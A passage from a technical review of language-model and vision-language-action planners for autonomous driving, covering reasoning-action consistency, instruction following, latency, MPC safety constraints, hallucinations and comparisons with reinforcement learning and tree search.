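This measure is strict because one mismatch is enough to count against a model. On average, Alpamayo 2 still carried out 56% of the actions it described. When the reasoning and the trajectory disagreed, the reasoning was usually right, and having a simple motion program carry out the stated actions instead typically improved the plan.

That supports the idea that language models have useful driving commonsense, but VLAs often express this knowledge in their text without applying it to their driving. The remedy resembles DiLu's original design.

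Wagner and colleagues also found that driving models with written reasoning generally did better on these scenarios than models without it. Alpamayo 2, which writes out its reasoning, had an average distance error of 2.5 metres, compared with 10.9 for UniAD, which does not. But AutoVLA, another reasoning model, did worse than UniAD, with an error of 22.1 metres. The models also differ in size, age and training data. Removing the reasoning sometimes improved a model's plans and sometimes made them worse.

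Written reasoning might still help during training even if it doesn't later affect the trajectory. According to Manalu and colleagues, Song and colleagues tested this by training models with and without written reasoning. Planning could stay strong without the reasoning, and even without images, but got worse without the text input that accompanied the images.

### Following a passenger's instruction

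*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLAs do what a passenger tells them. A car that always turns left will pass a test that asks for a left turn, so *Language2Drive* runs each scene twice with different instructions, such as turning left and continuing straight. Both runs start from the same conditions, and a planner with full information first confirms that both instructions can be followed.

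The instructions range from simple turns to keeping a speed over a stretch of road, parking in a numbered space and visiting two places in order. Each instruction is paired with a program that checks whether the car did what was asked. There are 64 such pairs in CARLA, each with three wordings of the instruction, and another 30 in scenes reconstructed from real recordings.

In CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 completed 8.1% of the instructions and SimLingo 7.8%. Each completed both instructions in only 1% of pairs. LMDrive had the highest rate for single instructions, at 12.2%, but never completed both in a pair. In 93.2% of successes across the six main systems, the system did not complete the other instruction in the pair.

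Most of this last figure follows from how rarely the cars succeeded, so it doesn't prove that they ignored their passengers. If the two runs in each pair had been unrelated, with the same success rates, about 91% of successes would still have lacked a match. Many of the tasks, such as finding a numbered parking space, were probably also unlike anything in the models' training.

Other results are more convincing. LMDrive completed 14 of the instructions in all three wordings but failed every alternative, which suggests that it was carrying out a preferred manoeuvre. In one reconstructed scene, Alpamayo 1.5 kept its lane both when told to keep it and when told to move left, and scored the full 100 for driving each time. You and colleagues compared planned trajectories for 441 pairs of instructions in recorded scenes from Waymo. The two correct trajectories in each pair were 3.96 metres apart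 on average, while those of the four tested models were only 0.18 to 0.36 metres apart.

Alpamayo 1.5 both passed and followed another vehicle when asked, and SimLingo kept to two different speed ranges. But in CARLA, no system completed both instructions of any pair in all three wordings.

### Words and spatial relations

Training data may be one reason for the weak link between language and driving. Yang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (July 2026) that questions and answers about traffic teach a model to name what is in the image, but not the spatial relations it needs for planning. For example, a model can learn to answer that there is a cyclist on the right without learning how much room to leave. They also found that a model trained on text alone spread its attention across the image when it wrote waypoints, instead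 of concentrating on the road users that mattered.

DriveTeach-VLA replaces the question-answering stage with visual training. An object detector draws boxes around cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and other important objects. One copy of the vision encoder processes the image with the boxes, and another is trained to produce similar features from the plain image. The second copy thus learns to pick out these objects without the boxes.

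The same model also learns to mark the human driver's future path in the image. While driving, it passes its predicted points as text to a second model, which writes its reasoning and the trajectory in metres. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each change on the first version of NAVSIM:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 84.8 |
| Questions and answers, written reasoning | 86.4 |
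| Visual training, written reasoning | 87.1 |
| Visual training, path in the image, written reasoning | 88.2 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 90.4 |

The remedy raised the score by 1.8 points before reinforcement learning. But training on the questions and written reasoning had already added 1.6 points to the base model, so the model evidently learned something useful from text. Part of the improvement also depends on using two models, since the score was 87.0 instead of 88.2 when one model did both jobs in turn.

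The path-marking model also scored 87.3 on its own, with its image points converted directly into road positions. It beat the model trained on questions and written reasoning, even though it writes no reasoning itself. For ordinary driving, locating the path in the image seems to help at least as much as being able to explain the scene.

*GeoVLDrive* gives some support to the criticism. It compared geometry-based training with ordinary fine-tuning, using the same data and models of the same size. Geometry-based training raised the score on questions about positions and motion from 84.6% to 89.2%, but the score on general driving questions only from 67.0% to 68.6%.

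### Use in real cars

Companies' own papers describe tests of these models in vehicles. *Alpamayo-R1* credits three contributors with on-vehicle tests of NVIDIA's model, which plans the car's whole path. In November 2026, the carmaker Xiaomi reported in *DriveFoundry* that real-vehicle tests had shown its VLA, Xiaomi-Drive-o1, could run within the limits of a car's computer. This finding does not establish that the model would drive safely for customers.

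Xiaomi is aiming at driver assistance and conditional automation, where a person supervises the car or must be ready to take over. In simulation, its 9-billion-parameter model outperformed Alpamayo 1.5 on every measure. Compared with the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, it left the road less often and had fewer close encounters, but it made less progress and had a lower overall score.

Xiaomi-Drive-o1 passes most of its reasoning between tasks as internal vectors, because writing everything out in words takes time and loses information. In ordinary scenes, it proposes several trajectories and rates them immediately. It reasons further only when the expected benefit justifies the extra computation. A separate rule-based program removes infeasible trajectories before the model chooses one.

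## Response time and safety checks

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 30 metres for every second a language model takes to answer. A language-model planner therefore has to answer quickly, or another program has to drive safely until it does. The answer may also be wrong, so some systems check it before the car acts on it.

### From seconds to metres

Wen and colleagues list DiLu's delay of 5 to 10 seconds among its limitations. A car at 30 m/s would travel 150 to 300 metres in that time. Sha and colleagues measured an average of 2.5 seconds for LanguageMPC, with 2,000 to 4,000 tokens per decision. At the same speed, the car would travel 75 metres. These older figures come from remote calls to GPT-3.5, and DiLu's includes the response time of OpenAI's service, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a small model could respond inside a car.

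*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of 43 milliseconds for LAD, a planner built on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. A car moving at 108 km/h travels about 1.3 metres in that time.

| System | Time per decision | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 5–10 s | 150–300 m |
| LanguageMPC | 2.5 s on average | 75 m |
| LanguageMPC, shortened for emergencies | under 1.5 s | under 45 m |
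| LAD, writing up to 40 tokens | 0.222 s | 6.7 m |
| LAD, writing up to 10 tokens | 0.102 s | 3.1 m |
| LAD, writing nothing | 0.043 s | 1.3 m |

These distances apply to a stationary obstacle, such as a broken-down truck. Behind a moving car, the gap shrinks less during the delay. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the front car brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 19 metres in 2.5 seconds and by less than a centimetre in 43 milliseconds. After 2.5 seconds, the rear car is also travelling 15 m/s faster than the front car and still has most of its braking to do.

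The delay in responding to a change can be almost twice the quoted time for a single call. A language model works from a snapshot of the scene taken at the start of each call. If something changes just after the snapshot, a system that makes one call at a time will not respond to it until the next call ends. With 2.5-second calls, the delay could be nearly five seconds.

### A slow adviser above a fast controller

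LanguageMPC deals with the delay by updating GPT-3.5's guidance every few seconds while the MPC keeps computing new controls from fresh measurements between updates. The car can therefore brake for a slowing vehicle without waiting for GPT-3.5. Sha and colleagues argue that this update rate is fast enough for most situations because high-level driving decisions change slowly.

That is plausible for a decision such as whether to overtake after a junction, but it works less well when the old advice has become the problem, as with an outdated mask.

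Sha and colleagues added a rule-based check for emergencies that runs before the language model. When the check finds one, GPT-3.5 skips the choice of paths and the mask, and sets only the recommended action and the weights. This cuts the token count to under 1,500 and the delay to under 1.5 seconds, during which the car can still travel up to 45 metres.

Sha and colleagues tested LanguageMPC and plain MPC in 25 scenes with a slow vehicle placed suddenly in front of the car. LanguageMPC collided in three and plain MPC in eight, so the language model's advice seems to have helped. But those three were LanguageMPC's only collisions in the five types of scene tested, and they acknowledge that LanguageMPC may be too slow for events that unfold in less than a second.

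Smaller models respond faster. Ghosh and colleagues list times for three sizes of DriveGPT4-V2, a camera-based driving model, all without written reasoning. The versions with 8 billion, 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion parameters take 2.5, 0.345 and 0.124 seconds respectively. A car moving at 30 m/s travels about 71 metres less before the smallest version responds than before the largest does. However, the smaller versions probably lack some of the general knowledge that was the reason for using a language model.

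### A plan that is always ready

LAD can also produce a complete plan at any point, without first finishing its written reasoning. Ghosh and colleagues call this interruptible inference. In most earlier designs with written reasoning, the trajectory comes after the text, so a longer explanation delays the plan, and an interrupted GPT-Driver answer might contain no waypoints.

LAD takes structured data about lanes, vehicles and obstacles as input. An encoder converts each item into a vector, and small adapter networks convert these vectors into the form that the language model, Qwen3-0.6B, uses for words. The prompt ends with a special marker for the plan. A small network uses the model's internal vector at that marker to score a fixed list of trajectories, and LAD picks the highest-scoring one. This needs only one forward pass, a single run of the input through the model.

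If there is more time, Qwen first writes its reasoning, and the program inserts the marker after it. A safety monitor that needs a plan immediately could have the program insert the marker early. To prepare the model for this, Ghosh and colleagues cut off the reasoning at random points during training and saw no loss in planning performance.

In 102 milliseconds, LAD produces only a very short piece of reasoning. It fills two gaps in a fixed sentence, one for the type of situation and one for the meta-action. For example, it might write that the car is passing through a pick-up zone and turning left. This sentence labels the scene but has no room for reasoning about why a truck has stopped or whether it will move again.

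Ghosh and colleagues believe the written tokens improve the plan. In their ablation, they added language data during training but did not compare the finished planner with and without written tokens. LAD drives well for a learned planner, but it isn't clear how much of that comes from the extra 59 milliseconds of computation.

The timing results also have practical limits. Ghosh and colleagues fixed the number of tokens in advance, so they did not test interruptions under changing deadlines. The times are averages over 1,000 calls on one NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, and exclude the processing of raw sensor data. A carmaker would need to know the slowest response on the car's own computer while perception is also running.

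### Turning the answer into a constraint

A fast answer can still be unsafe. LanguageMPC treats the language model's advice as a soft cost and does not test whether it is compatible with a safe plan. *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) makes the model's choice a hard constraint, and the controller rejects any choice for which it cannot find a safe plan.

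They used a three-lane motorway in highway-env. GPT-4 receives a text description of the nearby cars, with their relative positions and speeds, the time to collision and their likely intentions. It answers with one of the three lanes, which we can call $\ell$. The MPC then looks for the best plan over the next $k$ steps:

$$\min_u\ -x_{t+k}+\sum_{i=t}^{t+k-1}\lVert u_{i+1}-u_i\rVert$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1}=f(s_i,u_i),\qquad y_{\min}\le y_i\le y_{\max},\qquad \text{lane}(y_i)=\ell,$$

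$$|x_i-\underline{x}_i^{\,j}|\ge L\ \text{ and }\ |x_i-\overline{x}_i^{\,j}|\ge L\quad\text{for every car } j \text{ in lane } \ell$$

Here $x$ is the car's position along the road and $y$ its position across it. The variable $s$ combines the car's position and speed, and $u$ contains the acceleration and steering. The first term rewards distance covered, and the sum penalises abrupt changes in the controls. The function $f$ describes how the car moves. For each other car, a prediction program supplies an interval from $\underline{x}^{\,j}$ to $\overline{x}^{\,j}$ instead of an exact position, and $L$ is the minimum distance to both ends of the interval.

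GPT-4's choice fixes the lane $\ell$, so the planner does not have to solve for it. Otherwise, $\ell$ would be another unknown, equal to 0, 1 or 2 at each step, and the set of cars to avoid would depend on it. Problems that mix whole-number and continuous unknowns are hard to optimise, and Wang and colleagues found that this one often had no feasible solution.

A program could also choose the lane without commonsense. With only three lanes, it could solve the simpler problem once for each lane and take the best plan. Wang and colleagues did not report a comparison with this method, so we can't tell how much GPT-4 contributed beyond what the MPC could do alone.

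The MPC also serves as the safety check. If it finds a feasible plan, the car follows it for a few steps. If it finds none, GPT-4 receives that result and has to choose again. If every choice fails, a braking rule takes over. The car stays in its lane and brakes at

$$a=-\frac{v_e^2-v_l^2}{2(\underline{x}_l-x_e-\epsilon)}$$

where $v_e$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the car ahead, $x_e$ is the ego vehicle's position, $\underline{x}_l$ is the nearest position the car ahead might have, and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. The expression in brackets is the usable gap. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s, with a usable gap of 50 metres, the result is −(900 − 400) / 100, or −5 m/s². At that rate, it takes two seconds to match the other car's speed.

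The formula is cautious because it ignores the distance that the car ahead covers in the meantime. If that car kept moving at 20 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² would be enough. At short range, the formula can call for harder braking than the road allows. With a usable gap of 20 metres, it gives −12.5 m/s², while a dry road allows only about 7.8 m/s².

The braking rule also does not account for the car behind. Wang and colleagues justify this by noting that the ego vehicle usually drives faster than the simulated traffic, but on a real motorway another car may well be following closely.

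### What the tests support

Wang and colleagues first ran five episodes of 300 control steps each, in which GPT-4 made a new decision every five steps. Their system had no collisions and averaged 34.3 m/s. *Drive Like a Human*, Fu and colleagues' 2023 system, crashed in four episodes, and a failed call to its language model spoiled the fifth. Fu's system received the same uncertain predictions but used a simpler controller and a safety rule of thumb that ignored vehicle dynamics. The result therefore favours the MPC and its constraints, and is little evidence of which system had better commonsense.

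The average delay was 1.7 seconds for Wang and colleagues' system and 55.5 seconds for *Drive Like a Human*. Wang and colleagues describe both delays as unrealistic for real driving. The 1.7-second average seems to include steps that run only the MPC, without calling GPT-4. If so, the average wait for a new decision from GPT-4 was longer.

The second test was a lane change into traffic. The language model moves through three states, called "Stay", "Attempt" and "Finish". In the "Attempt" state, the car moves to the line between the lanes and observes whether the driver behind in the new lane makes room. The model uses the last three steps to classify that driver as cooperative or aggressive. A "reflection" module checks that each change of state follows the rules and leaves enough time to collision.

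| Version | Collisions | Completed lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0% | 100% |
| Without the reflection module | 0% | 92.3% |
| Without the failsafe | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| *Drive Like a Human* | 47.1% | 41.2% |

Wang and colleagues report 17 episodes. The 47.1% collision rate matches 8 collisions in 17 episodes, but 23.1% and 92.3% match 3 and 12 out of 13, so the two reduced versions probably ran in only 13 episodes.

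The full system had no collisions and *Drive Like a Human* had eight, which is good evidence that the full system is safer in this simulator. The evidence that the failsafe helps is weaker. If it made no difference, all three collisions would still fall among the 13 episodes without it about 7% of the time. The test is also too small to establish a low collision rate, because a system that crashed in 16% of its lane changes would complete 17 of them without a crash about one time in 20.

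A stronger safety claim has to rest on the constraints themselves, which assume that the MPC's model of the car's motion is accurate and that every other car stays within its predicted interval. A patch of ice would break the first assumption, and a driver who brakes harder than predicted would break the second. A plan that passed the check could then still end in a collision.

The published constraints also leave two gaps. They cover only the cars in the chosen lane, although a car changing lanes is still partly in its old one. They would also allow the ego vehicle to be within the range of positions another car might occupy, if that range is wide enough. For example, if the other car might be anywhere from 40 to 60 metres ahead and $L$ is 5 metres, a position of 50 metres satisfies both distance conditions, even though the other car could be there. The program may handle these cases separately.

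### Wrong distances and invented objects

How much a check can help depends on the kind of mistake. Wrong distances, like those in DiLu and BIRDriver, are the easiest to contain, because a model predictive controller that works from measured positions can reject an unsafe manoeuvre that results from them.

Invented objects are harder to deal with. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested three VLAs, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo, in CARLA scenes that each contained one important feature, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign. Three general-purpose language models checked the VLAs' written reasoning against the actual scene by majority vote, and their labels agreed closely with human ones. In pedestrian scenes, ORION's reasoning included invented objects in up to 72% of cases, compared with 3% to 21% for the Alpamayo versions, even though only ORION had trained on CARLA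 images.

Nguyen and colleagues inspected 126 of ORION's answers by hand and also found contradictions in 14.3% of them, compared with less than 0.2% for Alpamayo. When a pedestrian was in the car's lane, 10 to 20 metres ahead, ORION's answers mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time.

A driving model can stop the car for an object that exists only in its reasoning text. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 generated text about speed bumps and animals that were not there, got stuck and failed to finish in all four trials. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. On an empty city road, text about a car ahead left it 20 metres behind its usual position after 5.9 seconds.

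This seems to conflict with *CausalDriveBench*, in which changing the text had no measurable effect on the same model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that their own results overstate the effect, because CARLA's computer-generated images are unfamiliar to Alpamayo and it is probably worse at interpreting them. If so, false reasoning may do the most harm when the camera image is hard to interpret, which is also when a developer would most want commonsense to help.

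Occasional errors may do little damage if other parts of the system correct them. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes tests that deliberately added hallucinations to a driving system. Hallucinations added with a probability of 1% or 5% did not significantly change the odds of an accident, but at 50% the odds were 8.53 times as high. At that level, an accident risk of 5% would rise to about 31%. These probabilities are not directly comparable with the rates for ORION and Alpamayo, whose written errors do not always affect the trajectory.

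### Inconsistent answers and false alarms

Models sometimes answer a question correctly once and wrongly when asked again. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models each multiple-choice question about a driving scene several times, reordering the options each time. GPT-4o answered 76.2% correctly in a single round but only 66.1% correctly in every round. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 79.1% and 69.1%, and for an older 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, 55.1% and 33.8%. A planner could repeat each question to find answers that change, but that takes more time or computing power.

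The language of the prompt can also affect which manoeuvre a model chooses. In *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Bao, Zhao and Li (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 text descriptions of a motorway merge and asked them to choose between forcing their way in, negotiating and waiting. French prompts made the forceful choice roughly 14 percentage points more likely than English ones. GPT-4o chose to wait much more often than the other two models. The scenarios have no single right answer, so these differences aren't errors in themselves, but translating the prompt or changing the model may also change how the car drives.

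False alarms are a particular problem for general-purpose models. Pei, Wu and colleagues gave several models the British theory test for learner drivers (*Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*). GPT-4o correctly answered 96.6% of the text-only questions and 79.8% of those with pictures; the pass mark is 86%. In video clips, it then had to find developing hazards, which are dangers that require the driver to change speed or direction. It missed only 2 of the 272 frames with a hazard but also reported a hazard in 1,139 of the 1,223 frames without one.

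Only 19% of its warnings were correct, compared with 18% for a program that reported a hazard in every frame. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better, raising false alarms in 962 of the hazard-free frames and missing 7 hazards. In one example, GPT-4o advised slowing down for a pedestrian on the pavement who might step into the road. This is reasonable, but a car that acted on every such warning would make little progress. Pei and colleagues suggest that the prompt, the lack of driving-specific training and a general training bias towards caution may all have contributed.

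A collision check like Wang and colleagues' rejects plans that come too close to another car, so it would not correct a car that slows down for no reason on an empty road.

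## Results against reinforcement learning and tree search

Much of the evidence that language models drive better than reinforcement learning comes from tests that count only collisions, so a planner can score well by being overly cautious. The most detailed comparison, which tests LanguageMPC, also measures travel time and the effect on other traffic.

### LanguageMPC and four learned drivers

Sha and colleagues compared LanguageMPC with plain MPC and four reinforcement-learning methods: DQN, PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and finite-horizon approximate dynamic programming (ADP). SAC adds a reward for varied actions, which helps the network explore. ADP trains a network to minimise the total cost of the next few steps.

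All four received the same observations as the MPC and trained for 200,000 epochs on random scenes of the types used in the test. The MPC was a strong baseline because a laboratory at Tsinghua University had tuned it and checked it on real vehicles.

Sha and colleagues left out easy scenes, such as driving straight along a lane, and kept 25 difficult ones of each type. The table gives the overall cost, where lower is better, with the number of collisions in brackets. The last row gives the number of scenes in which the car did not arrive within 200 seconds.

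| Scenes | MPC | DQN | PPO | SAC | ADP | LanguageMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions with signals | 160.2 (2) | 173.6 (6) | 168.6 (7) | 172.8 (6) | 179.6 (6) | 96.1 (0) |
| Junctions without signals | 235.6 (2) | 262.7 (7) | 251.2 (8) | 261.9 (7) | 255.1 (9) | 145.7 (0) |
| Lanes | 18.9 (0) | 17.7 (0) | 17.7 (0) | 17.6 (0) | 16.5 (0) | 13.0 (0) |
| Roundabouts | 112.7 (1) | 115.5 (6) | 125.8 (4) | 121.9 (5) | 113.6 (5) | 110.3 (0) |
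| Sudden obstacles | 150.7 (8) | 157.2 (10) | 145.1 (10) | 140.3 (7) | 141.7 (11) | 128.7 (3) |
| Late, all scenes | 15 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

LanguageMPC had the lowest cost in every type of scene. Its cost at junctions with signals follows from the overall-cost formula:

$$13.9+1.5\times25.7+15\times1.31+20\times1.20=96.1$$

The same calculation gives DQN a cost of 173.6. DQN reached its destination sooner, in 14.3 seconds instead of 25.7, which lowered its cost by 17 points. But slowing other traffic more added 20 points, making nearby cars brake harder added 39, and driving closer to them added 36. Its six collisions added nothing.

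Sha and colleagues report in their introduction that LanguageMPC reduced costs by 18.1% compared with learning-based methods and 16.4% compared with optimisation-based ones. Neither figure is the average reduction in the table, which is between 24% and 28% across the five types of scene, depending on the competitor, or between 27% and 32% if the costs are added up first. Only the comparison with DQN in scenes with sudden obstacles gives 18.1%, and no comparison with MPC gives 16.4%. The two figures may come from an earlier version of the experiments. Sha and colleagues also write that LanguageMPC had no collisions, although their table lists three.

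Compared with plain MPC, the cost fell by 40% at junctions with signals but by only 2% at roundabouts, so an average across the two is not very informative.

Over all 125 scenes, the learned drivers had between 25 and 31 collisions each, plain MPC had 13 and LanguageMPC had three. The controller alone, without a language model, therefore had about half as many collisions as the learned drivers. However, it often got stuck. If late arrivals also count as failures, plain MPC failed in 28 scenes, about as many as the learned drivers, while LanguageMPC failed in six. GPT-3.5's advice clearly helped this controller in these scenes.

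It is harder to judge what the results mean for reinforcement learning in general. Sha and colleagues do not state the reward used to train the four methods. If it differed from the overall cost, the methods were trained for a different goal from the one they were tested on. They also had to learn to steer, whereas LanguageMPC started with a controller that could already follow a path.

### DiLu and GRAD

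Wen and colleagues compared DiLu with GRAD (Graph Representation for Autonomous Driving), a reinforcement-learning method that estimates where the surrounding cars will go and includes those paths in its picture of the scene. GRAD trained only on a four-lane motorway, and DiLu's 40 stored cases came from the same road. Both then drove on two busier roads without further training. Wang and colleagues list the success rates in their paper on Hybrid-Driving:

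| Traffic | GRAD | DiLu |
|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2 | 69% | 70% |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 47% | 65% |
| 5 lanes, density 3 | 10% | 35% |

The two were level on the familiar road. In the densest traffic, GRAD lost 85% of its original success rate and DiLu lost half.

These percentages are rough estimates. Wen and colleagues describe ten test scenarios per road, each with its own random seed. Seven successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89%, so the tie on the familiar road is weak evidence that the two drive equally well. But ten runs cannot produce a success rate of 65% or 35%, so DiLu probably drove at least 20 times on the busier roads. With 20 runs, the interval around 35% would be about 18% to 57%. GRAD's 10% is below that range, which suggests that DiLu's lead in dense traffic is real, unless GRAD's figure comes from very few runs.

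The amount of training is uncertain too. The main text gives 600,000 training episodes for GRAD, but the appendix gives 600,000 action steps. If each episode lasted 30 steps, 600,000 steps would be only 20,000 episodes. Comparing GRAD's training with DiLu's 40 cases also leaves out the text GPT-3.5 had already learned from.

GRAD's reward also puts it at a disadvantage in this test. GRAD earned 0.2 for each step it survived, plus up to 0.8 for speed, with no separate penalty for a crash. At its top speed of 32 m/s, it earned as much in six steps as in 30 steps at 10 m/s. DiLu was prompted to drive safely without collisions, which is what the test measured. Wen and colleagues found that GRAD often failed to brake in time for the car ahead and attributed this to a lack of human-like driving knowledge, but a reward mostly for speed would lead to the same mistake.

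The advantage did not come from GPT-3.5 alone, either. Without stored cases or other help, GPT-3.5 scored 7.5% in Wang and colleagues' tests, slightly below GRAD's 10% in the densest traffic and far below GRAD's 69% on the four-lane road.

### Language models and DQN with the same inputs

Anvar and colleagues removed some of these differences by giving their DQN and two language models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, the same four numbers as input and the same five meta-actions to choose from. The models drove 100 runs in each of three highway-env settings: an ordinary motorway, a simplified version that runs faster, and a merge. The table shows the share of runs without a collision and the average speed.

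| Driver | Motorway | Simplified motorway | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 20,000 training steps | 63%, 28.3 m/s | 64%, 27.4 m/s | 62%, 27.7 m/s |
| DQN, 50,000 training steps | 89%, 26.8 m/s | 79%, 26.4 m/s | 73%, 27.4 m/s |
| Qwen3 alone | 87%, 22.3 m/s | 72%, 22.6 m/s | 31%, 25.6 m/s |
| Gemma3 alone | 91%, 20.7 m/s | 94%, 20.5 m/s | 75%, 21.4 m/s |

Gemma3 had the highest success rate in every setting, but it drove near the minimum speed and never changed lanes. The longer-trained DQN was almost as successful on the ordinary motorway and at the merge, and drove about 6 m/s faster.

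Anvar and colleagues also gave both models three situations where a person would probably know what to do. In one, the car was travelling at 22 m/s, with one second to collision in its own lane and the left lane, and four seconds in the right lane. The prompt's rule for this case was to prefer the safest lane, but both models slowed down instead of moving right.

In the merge, Qwen3 averaged 25.6 m/s, its highest speed in any setting, and collided in 69% of its runs, which suggests that a model like this may collide more often when it drives faster. Anvar and colleagues note that the four numbers leave out turn signals and the positions of the other cars, which a driver would use to tell who is about to merge. That limits any driver, but the DQN succeeded in 73% of its runs with the same numbers and at a higher speed.

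A planner can also be cautious by making fewer manoeuvres. In *HighwayLLM*, Yildirim, Dagda and Fallah (2024) trained a DQN to choose between changing lanes and staying put, while IDM controlled the speed, in traffic taken from real motorway recordings. This setup averaged 3.84 collisions. The average fell to 2.0 when a language model turned the DQN's choices into waypoints, with three similar recorded trajectories in its prompt.

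In another version, the language model chose a manoeuvre independently. The car carried out the DQN's choice only if the two agreed, and otherwise kept its lane. Collisions fell to 0.28, and the average speed rose from 101 to 111 km/h, so slower driving does not explain the improvement. But the car must have made fewer lane changes than the DQN selected. If most of the collisions happened during lane changes, blocking 93% of lane changes at random would have reduced collisions about as much. Yildirim and colleagues did not compare the language model with random blocking, or test it driving alone.

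### Tree search

Literature searches have found no study that compares a language-model driver with Monte Carlo tree search. The papers on DiLu, LanguageMPC and GPT-Driver contain no such comparison. Fu and colleagues' example of a search-based agent shows a poorly chosen objective more than a limit of search.

This gap is important because DiLu, unlike MCTS, chooses an action without simulating its consequences. Experiments by Hoel and colleagues show how much such simulation can affect results.

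The simulation used a four-lane motorway, where a 12-metre truck shared the road with about 20 cars. In the harder of two tasks, the truck started in the leftmost lane and had to be in the rightmost lane at an exit 1,000 metres ahead. Every 0.75 seconds, it could change lanes, adjust its cruise control or do neither.

Their method combines MCTS with a neural network that looks at the traffic and gives each action a prior probability $P(s,a)$ of being the right one. The search then explores the action with the highest value of

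$$\frac{Q(s,a)}{Q_{\max}}+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)+1}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

where $Q_{\max}$ is the highest return possible and the other symbols have the same meaning as in plain MCTS. Suppose the search has tried "keep lane" 14 times, with an average of 0.55 and a prior of 0.2, and "slow down" once, with an average of 0.50 and a prior of 0.6. With $c$ = 0.1, the totals are about 0.56 and 0.62, so it explores slowing down next.

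The network and the search also improve each other during training. The network learns to predict which actions the search will prefer and how much reward will follow, and its better predictions then direct the search towards more useful futures. In 100 test runs, the drivers reached the exit this often:

| Driver | Simulated futures per decision | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the network | 2,000 | 100% |
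| Search guided by the network | 10 | about 70% |
| Plain search | 2,000 | 70% |
| IDM, moving right whenever safe | none | 54% |
| Network without search | none | 14% |

One situation shows why the combination worked best. The truck was 300 metres from the exit, with six cars in the other lanes, all travelling at 21 m/s. It could reach the exit only by first slowing down and then moving right behind the other cars. The guided search was the only method that slowed down. Plain search never found this sequence, so it stayed in its lane to avoid the small lane-change penalty. The rule-based driver accelerated and missed the exit.

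Most drivers would know to drop back and pull in behind. A language model might therefore supply good prior probabilities, even if it cannot predict exactly when each gap will open.

The experiment made the task easier for search in several ways. The program simulated other cars with the same IDM and lane-change rules that controlled them in the test, although it had to estimate each driver's settings from the car's motion. It knew the exact position and speed of every vehicle within 100 metres. Hoel and colleagues also removed every action that would lead to a collision, so their figures measure planning ability, not safety, and can't be compared with DiLu's success rates. The 14% is also a poor measure of reinforcement learning in general, because they trained the network to guide a search. In their easier task, driving efficiently along the motorway, the network alone beat IDM with a lane-change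 rule.

Training took about 100,000 decisions, or roughly 20 hours of simulated driving. LeCun gave the same figure for a teenager learning to drive, but this system also simulates 2,000 futures before each decision. An earlier DQN from the same group needed about ten times as many decisions to do similarly well on the easier task.

Later work has extended tree search beyond motorways. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Behavior Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2023) applies plain search to sudden cut-ins and left turns across traffic, but assumes perfect sensing and prediction. *TreeIRL* (2025), designed for city driving, uses a guided search and then has other planners, including IDM, extend the most promising branches into complete trajectories. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026), guidance again led to better decisions from the same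 number of simulated futures, although running the network takes extra time. A language-model driver that beat only plain search would therefore not have beaten the best available version of tree search.

### What could explain the advantage

Knowledge of right of way could explain why LanguageMPC made its largest gains at junctions. In one scene, a learned driving policy overtook another car inside the junction, while LanguageMPC waited for that car to leave. But some of this knowledge may have come from the traffic rules that Sha and colleagues included in the prompt. Right of way also explains little of DiLu's lead over GRAD, since both were tested on a motorway without junctions.

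Plain caution is a better explanation for several of the motorway results. It accounts for most of what Anvar and colleagues measured, and it agrees with Jia and Li's finding that one sentence of cautious advice prevented almost every collision. It could also explain part of LanguageMPC's success at junctions, where its car took much longer than DQN's to get through.

Caution is a less convincing explanation for LanguageMPC's safety at roundabouts, where it had no collisions and DQN had six. Their travel times there were almost the same, at 31.9 seconds for LanguageMPC and 31.2 for DQN. In the scenes with sudden obstacles, LanguageMPC was both safer and slightly faster than DQN. Part of the safety gain at roundabouts again comes from the controller, since plain MPC had only one collision there.

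Another possible advantage is that a language model can follow a goal stated in words, so nobody has to write a reward. GRAD shows that a reward can favour the wrong behaviour. Yet Anvar and colleagues' DQN, whose reward did penalise collisions, almost matched the language models on the ordinary motorway. The language models' prompt also contained six guidelines with numerical thresholds, which someone had to write and could get wrong. DiLu likewise depends on hand-written cases, and LanguageMPC on a prepared pool of weights.

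DiLu's smaller decline in dense traffic is the best evidence that language helps with unfamiliar conditions. But GRAD had trained at only one traffic density, and training it on a range of densities might have prevented much of its decline. A learned driver does not always fail on a new road. Anvar and colleagues trained their DQN only on the simplified motorway, where it avoided collisions in 79% of runs, and it still avoided them in 73% of runs at the merge. Its four inputs probably helped, because a time to collision means the same thing on any road. Hybrid-Driving's graph may help in the same way.

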